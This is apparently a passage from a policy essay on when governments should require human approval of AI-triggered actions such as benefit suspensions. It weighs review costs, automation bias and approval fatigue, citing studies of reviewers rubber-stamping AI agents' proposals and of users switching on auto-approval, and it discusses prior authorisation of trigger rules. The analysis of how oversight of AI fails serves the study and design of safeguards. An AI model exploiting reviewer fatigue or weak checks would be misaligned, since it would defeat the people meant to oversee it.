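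The US Medicare programme, which provides health insurance mainly to older people, is testing a similar division of labour. Its WISeR pilot began in six states in January 2026 and was planned to run until the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help check requests for certain treatments, such as some nerve stimulators and skin substitutes, before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician may turn a request down.

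The companies, however, receive a share of the spending they avert, so a clinician who works for one of them reviews cases for an employer that earns more when requests are refused. The clinician may be conscientious, but the promise that a human makes every refusal does not address this incentive. A patient in pain also has to wait while the company reviews the request.

Wrong approvals also cost money. Suppose an agency automatically pays 10,000 grants of £500 and 2 per cent go to people who do not qualify, a loss of £100,000. Checking every application at £10 each would cost the same amount. If reviewers caught half of the wrong payments, the checks would save only £50,000, so automatic approval would be cheaper. But if applicants learned which answers get through and the error rate tripled, the checks would save £150,000, more than they cost. A wrong approval can also hurt the recipient,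 who may spend the £500 in good faith and get a demand to repay it a year later.

### When a check is worth its cost

Both halves of this comparison, what a check costs and what it prevents, fit into a short calculation. Let p be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, L the loss if the agency carries out a wrong action, and c the share of wrong actions that the reviewer catches. Without review, the expected loss per action is p × L. With review, only the wrong actions that the reviewer misses cause a loss, so it falls to p × (1 − c) × L, but the agency also pays r for the review and d for the delay. Review is therefore worthwhile when

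p × c × L > r + d.

Suppose a British benefits agency runs an AI system like the one whose flags were right only 38 per cent of the time. Each suspension it proposes then has a 0.62 chance of being wrong. Assume that a wrongful suspension costs the household £400 and that a caseworker catches half of them. Assume also that each check costs £10 and the resulting delay costs £15, mainly in payments to people who are over the limit. Requiring approval prevents an expected loss of 0.62 × 0.5 × £400 = £124 per proposed suspension and costs £25, so the agency should require it.

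Suppose that 2 per cent of acknowledgement letters are wrong and that each wrong one costs £5, perhaps in phone calls to sort out the confusion. With the other figures unchanged, a check prevents an average loss of 0.02 × 0.5 × £5, or 5 pence, so it would not be worth paying £25 for it.

Changes in p or L can reverse the result. For the suspension, review pays for itself whenever p is above 12.5 per cent. A much better system, right 95 per cent of the time, would fall below this threshold, and review would prevent only £10 of expected loss. But if a missed rent payment led to late fees and a court letter, raising the loss from £400 to £1,500, the same review would prevent £37.50 and be worthwhile again. An agency that counts only the delayed payment in L, and not its consequences for the household, will therefore automate too few grants and too many suspensions.

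The calculation also compares a checked suspension only with an unchecked one, so it does not show whether the agency should be proposing suspensions on this evidence at all. With p at 0.62 and a reviewer who catches half of the errors, 45 per cent of the suspensions she releases would still be wrong, even if she released every correct one. The agency would pass the test while wrongly stopping payments on a large scale. It should improve the document reader or stop using it for suspensions.

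If a reviewer catches only one error in ten, the check prevents £24.80 in expected losses per flag and costs £25, so it fails the test by 20 pence. It is more sensible to conclude that no safeguard in the process works well enough for the action than that the agency can drop the check and suspend payments automatically, at an expected loss of £248 per flag.

If the law entitles a claimant to a hearing or requires an official to exercise discretion, the agency must comply even if doing so costs more than £124. The calculation also leaves out the harm caused when a reviewer blocks a correct action, which is small for a suspension but can be serious for an emergency grant.

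The average loss doesn't show how losses are distributed across households. If nine households lose £100 each and a tenth loses £3,100 because it is evicted, the average is £400, the same as if all ten had lost £400. An agency might reasonably require approval for households like the tenth, for example when the file shows rent arrears or a disability, even where the average loss is too low to require it. For actions that nobody can undo, it could also use the worst plausible loss instead of the average.

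### Why ratings can mislead

All these schemes depend on an estimate of the harm, usually made by the agency that wants to automate. The benefits agency would probably call a suspension reversible because it can pay the arrears, while a housing charity that has seen tenants evicted would choose "difficult to reverse". Canada's tool also tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring option would be a safer default, because the current rule gives a department that has not investigated a risk a better rating than one that has looked and found a problem.

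Outside review helps somewhat. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at levels II to IV must undergo peer review. Level I projects are exempt, although a department that underestimates its system's impact is most likely to place it at that level. According to Das and colleagues, the National Research Council's review of the visa triage system covered mainly its modelling, not how officers reach decisions.

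Departments also have to publish their assessments online, which provides another check. In the visa assessment, however, only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a longer explanation, and many of the documents it mentions are not public. The government's register of AI systems has a similar weakness. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examined all 409 entries and found that they describe the technology but reveal little about the discretion and training of the people who use it. Someone reading the register may not be able to tell whether anyone can overrule a system.

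One improvement would be to have someone other than the agency set the default rating. The US memorandum lists uses that are presumed to be high-impact, so an agency has to justify a lower rating. A similar list for triggered actions could start with stopping a payment, removing a licence and sending an armed patrol. The list would sometimes be too strict, but the agency would then have to justify a lower rating in writing before the AI first triggered the action.

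A second objection is that small harms add up. If the agency sends a million acknowledgement letters a year and 2 per cent are wrong, 20,000 people lose £5 each, or £100,000 in total. Approving every letter in advance would cost £25 million, so the total loss doesn't justify requiring approval. The agency could instead check 2,000 letters at random after sending them, for £20,000. It would expect to find about 40 wrong ones, which is probably enough to reveal a pattern, such as most of them going to people with two surnames.

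Harms can also add up for one household. For example, the payment system might suspend a benefit, the housing office stop a subsidy, and a third system add the family to a list for checks. Each system's owner may honestly rate its own action as moderate, while the family loses most of its income in a week. The Canadian questionnaire asks whether a system will connect to other IT systems, but a yes or no answer doesn't show this combined harm. Somebody has to follow the whole chain of triggers and rate its total effect on the person.

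The way staff use a system can also change after it is rated. The Government of Canada requires a new assessment after a significant modification, but use can change without one. Its guidance on agents warns that teams may gradually treat rankings or summaries as decisions, even if the designers meant them only to support decisions. Departments must also review their assessments on a schedule, but they choose how often, so a change in use may go unnoticed until the next review. Models can also change through routine retraining. The reviewers of the visa system endorsed retraining its models every three months and recommended monitoring the process.

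To notice drift, an agency has to look at what its staff do. Under the draft of Canada's 2025 amendment, departments would document complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct problems. If caseworkers overruled one suspension in five in January and one in 200 in June, the system may have improved, or the caseworkers may have stopped checking. The guidance on agents suggests having experts occasionally do some of the work by hand and comparing the results, which would help show which explanation is right.

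The result of the cost test also depends on the proportion of claimants who are ineligible, which changes over time. When 2,000 of the agency's 10,000 claimants were ineligible, about 12 per cent of the system's flags were wrong. With the figures above, a check would prevent an average loss of about £24 and cost £25, so the agency might have dropped it. When only 50 claimants were ineligible, 87 per cent of the flags were wrong, and the same check would prevent an average loss of about £174. An agency that rated the action after the first run and never repeated the calculation would be suspending payments automatically when most of its flags were wrong.

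## The argument for requiring human approval, and the evidence on reviewers

Many people who want a human to approve automated actions would not give up that demand because a cost calculation went against it. They think a public body owes a human decision to anyone it burdens, for example by stopping a payment or sending a patrol. Their argument has four premises:

1. A public body may burden someone only through an official who answers for it.
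2. When a trigger fires automatically, no such official has judged the case.
3. A person who must approve the action will catch errors, as well as cases where the action is lawful but unsuitable.
4. The gain is worth the cost and the delay.

If all four premises hold, every triggered action that burdens someone needs approval before it happens. The first two establish only that an automatic trigger lacks something. The argument also needs the third, that an approver supplies what is missing. This is a claim about how people behave, so researchers have been able to test it.

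### An official who answers for the burden

A claimant cannot switch to another benefits agency. If hers stops her payment, she should at least be able to reach someone who can explain why, listen to what the software missed and correct any mistake. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, adds that social workers, judges and similar officials have discretion because rules written in advance cannot cover every situation they meet.

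Governments have nevertheless imposed burdens on people for decades without an official reviewing each case. A fixed penalty for a late tax return, for example, is the same for everybody. The head of the tax authority is accountable for it, and a taxpayer who thinks it is wrong can appeal. It is hard to see what the taxpayer would gain if a clerk had approved the penalty first.

This objection works for the penalty, which depends only on a date. It doesn't work for a payslip that needs interpreting, because nobody at the agency has taken responsibility for the claim that this bonus is a regular wage. Green accepts that a general right to a human decision may be unwise, but he thinks individual justice requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. Someone must therefore still answer for every burden, but where a rule and undisputed facts leave nothing to judge, they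 can answer for the rule rather than for each decision.

### Whether the trigger already contains a judgement

In the benefits agency, the second premise is less obvious than it seems. Whoever wrote the suspension rule had never heard of the claimant whose payment it stops, but they did decide in advance what should happen in all such cases. Officials follow standing instructions of this kind all the time, and a rule that a team has discussed for a month may reflect more thought than a decision a clerk makes just before leaving for the weekend.

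The difficulty is that the rule's author could foresee so little of what it would do. Anyone can work out in advance how an age limit will affect each person, but the author of a rule that relies on an AI document reader knows at best that about 15 of the day's 300 suspensions will be wrong, and cannot tell which. Other people may also use the output in ways the author never considered. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) gives the example of an AI summary of a police incident report. The summary seems like harmless office help, but a supervisor may then rely on it when deciding whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety.

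However, an approver does not automatically supply the missing judgement. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) argue in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that a person in the loop who routinely lets everything through provides no oversight.

### Hotline staff and a faulty score

Some of the best evidence that reviewers do catch errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, a statistical model gave them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child would end up in care was 18 or more, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. The fault fed the model wrong data, often zeros where a family had a record, so some families appeared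 with the wrong score, an error researchers could not ethically have introduced on purpose.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done in 11,802 cases from 2015 to 2017 (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020). Staff investigated 66 per cent of cases labelled mandatory, but only 57 per cent of those labelled by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 per cent of the rest. The findings from the visits largely supported these decisions. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15 per cent of the other investigated families in that band.

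So these reviewers did not follow the model blindly. But a gap of nine percentage points is modest, and staff still investigated more than half of the cases labelled by mistake. Some of those investigations were justified, because what a caller says can warrant a visit whatever the score. De-Arteaga and colleagues also measured the staff against the score the model should have shown, which is only a prediction.

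The staff had advantages that many reviewers lack. They had the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which held the correct data. They had also learned the job before the score was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. A caseworker who has only ever seen payslips through the AI system's summary would probably do worse.

### Why reviewers miss errors

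Green drew on a wider range of research and was much more pessimistic. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made by a machine alone, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". In his view, none of these approaches reliably protects people, because reviewers are poor at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

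Part of the explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Psychologists studied it in the 1990s with simulated flight tasks, and distinguish two kinds of error. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the machine gave no warning. In a commission error, someone follows the machine's advice despite contradictory information, as a caseworker would if she released a suspension when the payslip plainly said "bonus". An approval gate can prevent only commission errors, because it shows reviewers only the claimants the system flagged. According to Green, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output, and explanations of a result can make people trust it more when it is wrong.

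People do not always defer to software, however. Green describes American judges who frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, as well as police officers in London who greatly overestimated how often a live facial recognition system was right. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and AI, reports a trial in which judges followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. The problem seems to be that many reviewers trust and overrule the software in the wrong cases.

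In three studies in the Netherlands, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and found no sign that people deferred more to the algorithm. The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, which may have made officials wary of algorithms. The result is also little guide to how many errors officials would catch, because someone can accept bad advice as readily from a colleague as from a machine.

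A more worrying result is that human monitors in an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. Caseworkers who behaved this way would correct small slips in a wage figure but miss a payslip that belonged to someone else.

Two older European systems are often cited because staff rarely changed the result. In Spain, VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence, and police officers can raise the risk level. The auditing organisation Eticas reported in 2022 that officers kept the system's result in about 95 per cent of cases. In Poland, job centres used a scored questionnaire from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Staff could change a profile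 but did so in fewer than one case in 100, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Both systems calculated a score from answers to set questions, which is much simpler than reading documents with AI. But like people reviewing AI output, the staff already had a result on the screen and other people waiting.

Neither figure is enough to work out what share of the errors staff caught. If 6 per cent of VioGén's results were too low, officers who changed 5 per cent might have corrected nearly all of them. The Polish figure is harder to defend, because even if only 10 per cent of the profiles were wrong, staff who changed fewer than 1 per cent would have corrected less than a tenth of the errors.

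*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) relies on broader evidence from a survey of more than 100 studies by Vaccaro and colleagues. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Working together tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than people and improve it where it was not.

This finding weakens the third premise less than it first appears to. An approval gate only has to do better than the same trigger without a reviewer, and the trigger alone is not always better than the reviewer alone. If caseworkers read payslips more accurately than a system whose flags are right 38 per cent of the time, combining the two is more likely to improve results. Green sets a stricter standard, that the safeguard be reliable enough to justify using a flawed algorithm in the first place.

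It also matters which way a reviewer can override the system. When the American judges departed from the recommendation, they often did so to detain someone, so their discretion added burdens. A caseworker at an approval gate can only refuse a suspension or let it through, and a mistaken refusal costs the agency money but takes nothing from the claimant. Prejudice can still affect her decisions. Green reports that judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A caseworker could similarly favour some groups by reading their files more generously and refusing their suspensions more readily.

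### Approval fatigue

Reviewers can also stop checking even when they don't much trust the AI system. People who must approve a long series of similar requests, most of them harmless, tend to read them less and less carefully. Each check takes effort and usually finds nothing, while skipping one has no immediate consequence. This is called approval fatigue, and a more accurate AI system can make it worse. At 95 per cent precision, a caseworker who reviews 60 suspensions a day will encounter about three errors a day. At 99.5 per cent, she will encounter roughly one every three days, and may miss it because she has stopped reading carefully.

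Recent field data come mainly from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes that AI agents proposed to shared computer code in the first seven months of 2025. Reviewers approved 27.9 per cent of the proposals in their earliest reviews and 42.4 per cent in their latest, while the number of comments they wrote on the code fell by 22 per cent. Approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects during those months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient with everyone.

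Better code could also explain the rise in approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly. They favour habituation partly because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. This is weak evidence, because anyone who approves a change has less reason to comment on it. Reviews also took longer to arrive, with a median of 13.5 hours instead of 3.9, probably because proposals waited in longer queues. I would treat the study as a reason to expect fatigue in a benefits agency and to measure it there, not as an estimate of its size. Mistakes may also be harder to detect in an agency, because a wrongful suspension may come to light only if the claimant complains, while a programmer's mistake may crash the program.

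*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about AI agents that work with people's files. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of them. According to the paper, some users switch it on to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, the approval request was uninformative, typically showing a command without its effect on the files. A caseworker may not be able to switch on automatic approval, but she can click "approve" without opening the payslip, which has much the same effect.

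A high approval rate may not mean that staff have come to trust the system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners grant permissions to AI assistants, points out that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver. An agency that relaxed its checks because of such approvals would be weakening its safeguards when human review was already failing.

Reviewing can also be dull even when there is little of it. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI learning assistant used by 159 statistics students at a German university. The tutors had to comment on at least five conversations a week, a tiny load compared with that of a benefits agency. They disliked the repetition and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, but changes to the interface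 did not remove the tutors' doubts about whether their comments mattered. The study did not measure how many errors they missed.

### When checking an analysis means redoing it

A caseworker can check a single figure on the screen against a payslip. But large language models also write summaries, assessments and recommendations, and Relins and Birks argue that requiring a human to check these is often incoherent. In their example, from policing, a face-matching program gives an officer a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds information the program lacks, such as where the suspect was that day. But a general-purpose model that reads a case file and writes an analysis is doing the officer's own job. To find an error, the officer must either already know the correct analysis, in which case the model wasn't needed, or work it out from the file, which is the work the model was supposed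 to save. The agency therefore saves time only to the extent that it gives up the checking.

Relins and Birks add that well-written text persuades people whether or not it is right. They cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, with 19 models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models until methods and evidence exist for judging how the models behave in particular police tasks.

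Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Suppose a model reads a 200-page file and concludes that a claimant failed to report three changes of address, giving a page number for each. An official can open those three pages and confirm in ten minutes what might have taken her a day to find. She has to verify only the facts on which the action depends, not everything the model wrote.

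This reply does not address the model's omissions. If page 143 contains a letter in which the claimant did report one of the moves, the three cited pages will still look right. Asking the claimant for her side before acting would catch some omissions. The agency could also have staff redo a random 5 per cent of the files from scratch, which would show how often the model omits something important and still preserve most of the time savings. But for the other 95 per cent, Relins and Birks are right that a quick check gives no assurance that the analysis is complete.

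Their argument is weaker when a general-purpose model does a narrow task, such as checking whether a payslip shows a regular wage above 2,000 euros. That question has a right answer, and an agency can measure how often the model finds it. They would still class the system as general-purpose, as they would any system built on such a model, however narrow the product looks. Their objection applies fully to a free-text judgement such as "this family appears not to be cooperating".

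### What makes review better

Several changes could help reviewers catch more errors, although few of them have been through a field trial in a public body.

One remedy is to have the reviewer record her own judgement before she sees the AI's. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, considers this promising because it has improved people's decisions in experiments. A caseworker would open the payslip and enter "regular wage" or "one-off payment" before the screen showed the AI system's conclusion. This won't work if her queue contains only flagged cases, because she will know the system's conclusion before she opens the file. The agency would have to mix in some cases the system did not flag, which would mean extra work.

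Planted errors can show whether reviewers are still paying attention. In a working draft about AI agents in finance, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) suggest occasionally inserting a wrong but harmless proposal and intercepting it before it can take effect. Suppose the benefits agency plants 50 wrong proposals to suspend benefits over a few months and the caseworkers refuse 30. Their catch rate is about 60 per cent, with a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points either way. The planted cases need to resemble real mistakes, because obvious errors, such as a payslip for a million euros, would inflate the catch rate.

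Hsu and colleagues would also look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If the logs show that people approve everything by reflex, the agent no longer counts as one whose actions a person approves, even if its settings require approval. It moves to a more autonomous category, for agents that handle the whole task and ask for help when uncertain. Public bodies could use such logs to detect the token review that the EU guidelines already discount.

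The refusal rate is the easiest of these figures to collect, but it means little unless the agency knows how many refusals to expect. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), a study of six American systems, uses the rate to judge whether human oversight is merely nominal. At a precision of 38 per cent, reviewers should refuse about 62 per cent of the flags. If they refuse only 5 per cent, or 24 of 474, they can have caught at most 24 of the 294 errors. If precision were 95 per cent, a refusal rate of 5 per cent would be about right. The agency could estimate its system's precision through the occasional checks by hand that Canada's guidance on agents suggests.

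Reviewers also need practice and protection. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend training them on cases known to be wrong and ensuring that overrides do not count against them when managers measure how many cases they complete. A caseworker who phones a claimant and refuses a suspension after 20 minutes may have done the day's most useful work, but a target of 60 cases would make her look slow. Yu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, rotating reviewers and having someone take a second look after a long unbroken run of approvals. Most of these remedies work only if each reviewer has fewer cases, which raises the question of cost.

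### Twelve reviewers or four

The fourth premise is plausible for suspensions. On the figures used earlier for a British agency, a check costs £25, including the delay, and prevents an expected loss of £124.

Finding the staff is harder. Suppose the benefits agency runs its AI system over a new batch of 10,000 cases every working day and gets 474 flags each time, 180 of them correct. At 10 minutes per flag, checking each day's flags takes 79 hours. A reviewer who works seven hours a day can check 42, so the agency needs 12 reviewers, plus cover for illness and holidays.

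If the agency has only four reviewers, they can check 168 of the 474 flags raised each day, leaving 306. After 20 working days, the backlog is 6,120 flags, which would take them more than seven weeks to clear even if no new flags arrived. By then many of the payslips would be out of date. If the agency told the reviewers to check all 474 flags each day, they would have about three and a half minutes for each.

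Suppose that reviewers catch 80 per cent of errors in a ten-minute review and 40 per cent in a review of three and a half minutes, and that they release every correct suspension. The table compares what would happen to the 294 wrong flags on an average day.

| How four reviewers work | Wrongful suspensions per day |
|---|---|
| All 474 flags, 3.5 minutes each | 176 |
| 168 flags, 10 minutes each; the software cancels the rest | 21 |
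| 168 flags, 10 minutes each; the software carries out the rest | 211 |

Careful review of a few cases is therefore much safer than hurried review of all of them, but only if the software cancels any suspension that nobody has reviewed. Those cancellations also stop about 116 correct suspensions a day. The agency can reduce that number by choosing which 168 flags to review, for example those where the reported income is furthest above the limit.

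Changing a model's set-up can also drastically alter the number of reviews. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had a language model sort 1,200 questions to the British Prime Minister by topic, using eight reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as the wording of the instructions. All eight matched human labels 68 to 70 per cent of the time. But a rule that sent every answer with a score below 0.99 to a person would have selected 0.9 per cent of the answers under one set-up and 41 per cent under another. For 10,000 documents at ten minutes per review, the first would require three reviewers and the second 98. An agency that plans its staffing during a pilot and later changes the model's instructions may find that its reviewers are overwhelmed or have almost nothing to check.

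Green's objection to spending money on reviewers is more fundamental. He argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without many overrides, they should improve it, or stop using it if they cannot improve it enough. He would require agencies to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and to obtain public approval before using it. This is convincing for a system whose flags are wrong 62 per cent of the time, because twelve people would spend most of their day undoing its mistakes.

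But approval would still be needed even if the AI read every document perfectly, because someone would have to spot cases like the claimant whose contract ends on Friday.

The conclusion that every burdensome action needs approval therefore holds only if the agency can review them all. If it cannot, the actions left unreviewed are still unacceptable, because the first two premises still apply to them. The agency has to propose fewer suspensions, hire more people, or find an official who can properly answer for the rule as a whole.

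### The moral crumple zone

Requiring approval also puts the reviewer at risk of being blamed for the system's failures. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person closest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In her account, when the system fails, that person takes the blame even if they had little control over what it did, while the system and its makers come away largely unharmed.

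Green describes a case in Detroit that fits the pattern. Police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies that supplied the technology blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the detective and a commanding officer faced disciplinary action. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. He and the suppliers had decided to put the system into use, and Green holds them more responsible than the investigators.

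The investigators could have looked for other evidence before making an arrest, so some of the blame was fair. A caseworker with three and a half minutes per flag has less opportunity to check. If she approves a wrongful suspension and the family loses its flat, the file will show her name and when she clicked, but probably not that her manager needed 12 reviewers and had four. At Kenwood High School, too, much of the attention went to a principal who had missed a cancellation on a phone.

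Public assurances about human control can make it easier to blame staff when a decision is wrong, because they name those staff as the safeguard. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines the entry for Avola, a tool that applies legal rules to cases, in a public register of algorithms. The entry emphasises that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance", because caseworkers may defer to a tool that appears simply to apply the law. It presents this excessive trust as a possibility and does not report observing it in those caseworkers.

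Removing the reviewer would not solve the problem, because nobody could then stop a claimant's suspension. It would be fairer to hold people responsible for what they control. A caseworker should answer for ignoring a letter she had time to read. Whoever set the number of reviewers and the minutes per case should answer for errors that nobody could have caught in that time, and should have to sign for those figures before the first suspension goes out.

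## Approving the rule in advance

If an agency can't review every proposed action, an official can instead take responsibility for the rule that produces them. In this approach, called prior authorisation, people examine and approve a trigger rule, its limits and its test results before the rule is used, and single actions then need no approval. At the benefits agency, the head of payments might sign a document stating which message stops a payment, for how long, how many wrongful suspensions to expect from the test results, and who can switch the trigger off. The software could then suspend payment 4711 without further approval.

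Approving a rule in advance is easiest to justify when waiting for a person does more harm than acting without one. Some actions must happen within seconds, and others are too numerous for a person to review. A person may also be less reliable than the software. The best examples come from engineers who control physical equipment, and the older ones involve no machine learning.

### A barrier that closes by computer

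The Maeslant barrier protects Rotterdam and much of the surrounding province from storm surges. It has two gates, each 210 metres wide and 22 metres high. Closing it means letting water into the gates until they rest on the riverbed, which takes up to two hours, according to *Maeslant Barrier*, a page from Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch agency that runs the barrier.

A computer controls when the gates close. CGI, which built the system, says it uses readings from weather stations and buoys to recalculate the expected water levels near Rotterdam and Dordrecht every ten minutes. If the forecast reaches the threshold, which a photo caption on 360Cities gives as 3.00 metres above the Dutch reference level at Rotterdam, the computer signals a second one to close the barrier. People chose the threshold in advance, so the software only has to calculate whether the water will reach it.

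According to CGI, the responsible ministry left operators out of closure decisions because a person gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, which would have limited the barrier's reliability. Engineers usually give the original target as no more than one failure in 1,000 closures. Operator errors in approving closures would therefore have reached that limit on their own, leaving no room for failures caused by broken pumps or power cuts.

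The risk of failing to close the barrier depends on the operator's role. Suppose the computer and the operator each miss one dangerous surge in 1,000. If the operator has to approve the closure, a mistake by either leaves the barrier open, and the risk roughly doubles to two in 1,000. If either can start the closure, the barrier stays open only when both miss the same surge, which would happen once in a million surges if their mistakes were independent. The calculation therefore counts against requiring approval, but not against letting the operator close the barrier when the computer fails to. Letting either start the closure would, however, cause more unnecessary closures, which block ships on their way to the port.

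CGI calls the figure of one in 1,000 scientifically proven, but people's error rates vary greatly with the task, and operators get little practice at this one. The Maeslant barrier first closed in 2007 and has rarely had to close since, so an operator could work there for years without ever making a real decision to close it. Water News Europe's *World’s largest storm surge barrier closes for first time during storm* reports one closure, on 21 December 2023, when all six Dutch storm surge barriers closed.

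Leaving operators out did not make the barrier as reliable as its designers had hoped. Later analyses estimated its chance of failing to close at about one in 100. At that rate, an approving operator with an error rate of one in 1,000 would add only about a tenth to the risk, so the original argument is now much weaker. Even the newer estimate depends on engineers having thought of every way the barrier could fail. A thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Assessing Unaccounted Events and Their Possible Impact* (2025), examines events that the official analysis leaves out.

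### Seconds before the shaking

The barrier takes two hours to close, so an operator would have time to look at the forecast. ShakeAlert, the US earthquake warning system, leaves no such time. Sensors near the source of an earthquake pick up its first waves, and software sends out an alert that can arrive before the damaging waves. The alert can warn people by phone and also automatically slow trains and close valves.

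Suppose a train is travelling at 110 kilometres an hour, 100 kilometres from the source of an earthquake. Damaging waves travelling at 3.5 kilometres a second will reach it in about 29 seconds. If detecting the earthquake and delivering the alert take 10 seconds, the train has 19 seconds left to brake. If it slows by 3.6 kilometres an hour every second, it will be travelling at about 42 kilometres an hour when the shaking starts. If a controller first spends 15 seconds reading the alert and deciding whether to believe it, the train will still be travelling at about 96 kilometres an hour.

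On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) operates, announced a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened (USGS, *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery*, 2026). The alert reached phones hundreds of miles away, including in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to a letter of inquiry published by the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2025). Members of Congress asked which criteria determine whether an alert goes out.

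USGS traced the alert to five seismometers. Three produced false readings because communications between Reno and the processing centres had malfunctioned. A fourth was faulty, and a fifth, in a town, had picked up local noise. The software's safeguards against such signals were insufficient. This was a failure of data and filtering, not of a learned model, but an agency that relies on AI could make the same mistake of assuming that readings fail independently. If each of three stations independently gave a false reading in one minute out of 1,000, all three would do so together only once in a billion minutes, but one broken connection can cause all three false readings at once.

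The people monitoring the system could correct the alert only after it had gone out. FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* reports that staff on duty around the clock then checked the data and removed the earthquake from the web pages. According to a video caption on Dailymotion, some emergency call centres were already dealing with many calls by then, and the system had issued more than 170 accurate alerts since 2019. ShakeAlert's operations lead told KQED that this was the first "through and through false alert delivery" of its kind, though earlier alerts had sometimes gone to more people than they should have.

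One such failure alongside about 170 accurate alerts is a good record for this purpose, because slowing a train unnecessarily delays it by only a few minutes, while a train that doesn't slow in an earthquake may derail. USGS is changing how the software recognises false signals but wants to keep detection extremely fast. It can't simply wait for more stations to confirm an earthquake, because that would leave trains less time to brake.

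### AI in power stations and grids

Neither example shows that an AI system should have the same freedom. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is much more cautious. CISA, the US cyber security agency, wrote it with eight partner agencies, including the Dutch one. Operational technology means the systems that run physical equipment, such as dams, water treatment plants and traffic signals. The guidance is voluntary. It mainly covers machine learning, language models and AI agents, because engineers have long used simpler automation.

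CISA advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and warns that problems can escalate before staff notice them. It says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Where AI changes how equipment behaves, operators should add points at which a person can step in, for example when a reading crosses a safety threshold. They should also set performance levels below which the plant returns to non-AI systems.

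A person cannot usefully intervene in an action that has to happen within a second. CISA is also cautious about using AI where speed matters, because an AI system may be too slow for the equipment it controls. These points suggest leaving the fastest actions to conventional automation and using AI where there is time to check it. In one example from the guidance, an AI system predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, so engineers have plenty of time to inspect the machine before they replace anything.

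Electricity grids already work largely on this principle. In continental Europe, automatic relays start disconnecting groups of customers if the grid's frequency falls from its normal 50 hertz to 49. People decide beforehand which districts lose power first and which hospitals stay connected. Nobody approves each power cut as it happens, because the grid could collapse while they considered it.

CISA mentions equipment suppliers' AI models that predict how grid frequency will behave. If such a prediction went straight to the relays instead of an operator's screen, it could cut off a city's power without anyone assessing it first. The EU's AI Act classes AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk. Their users must be able to oversee and interrupt them, but the Act does not require a person to approve each action. As with the rule on biometric matches, these duties now apply only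 from December 2027.

### Finland's published rules

Finland bases automated administration on prior authorisation. Finnish Customs explains that the country's law, in force since 1 May 2023, gives authorities the legal basis that Article 22 of the GDPR requires. Without such a law, signing a rule in advance would not be enough, because each decision would still be solely automated.

According to Job Market Finland's *Instructions and support*, an authority may automate a matter that needs no case-by-case consideration. The software must follow processing rules that the authority drew up beforehand from the applicable law and "prior discretion". Under the Finnish wording, officials may have used some discretion when they wrote the rules, whereas Germany's general rule does not allow software to handle discretionary matters at all. Hirvonen (2023), a legal researcher, described the bill as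 limited to rule-based, fully automated decisions. The transport agency Traficom says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

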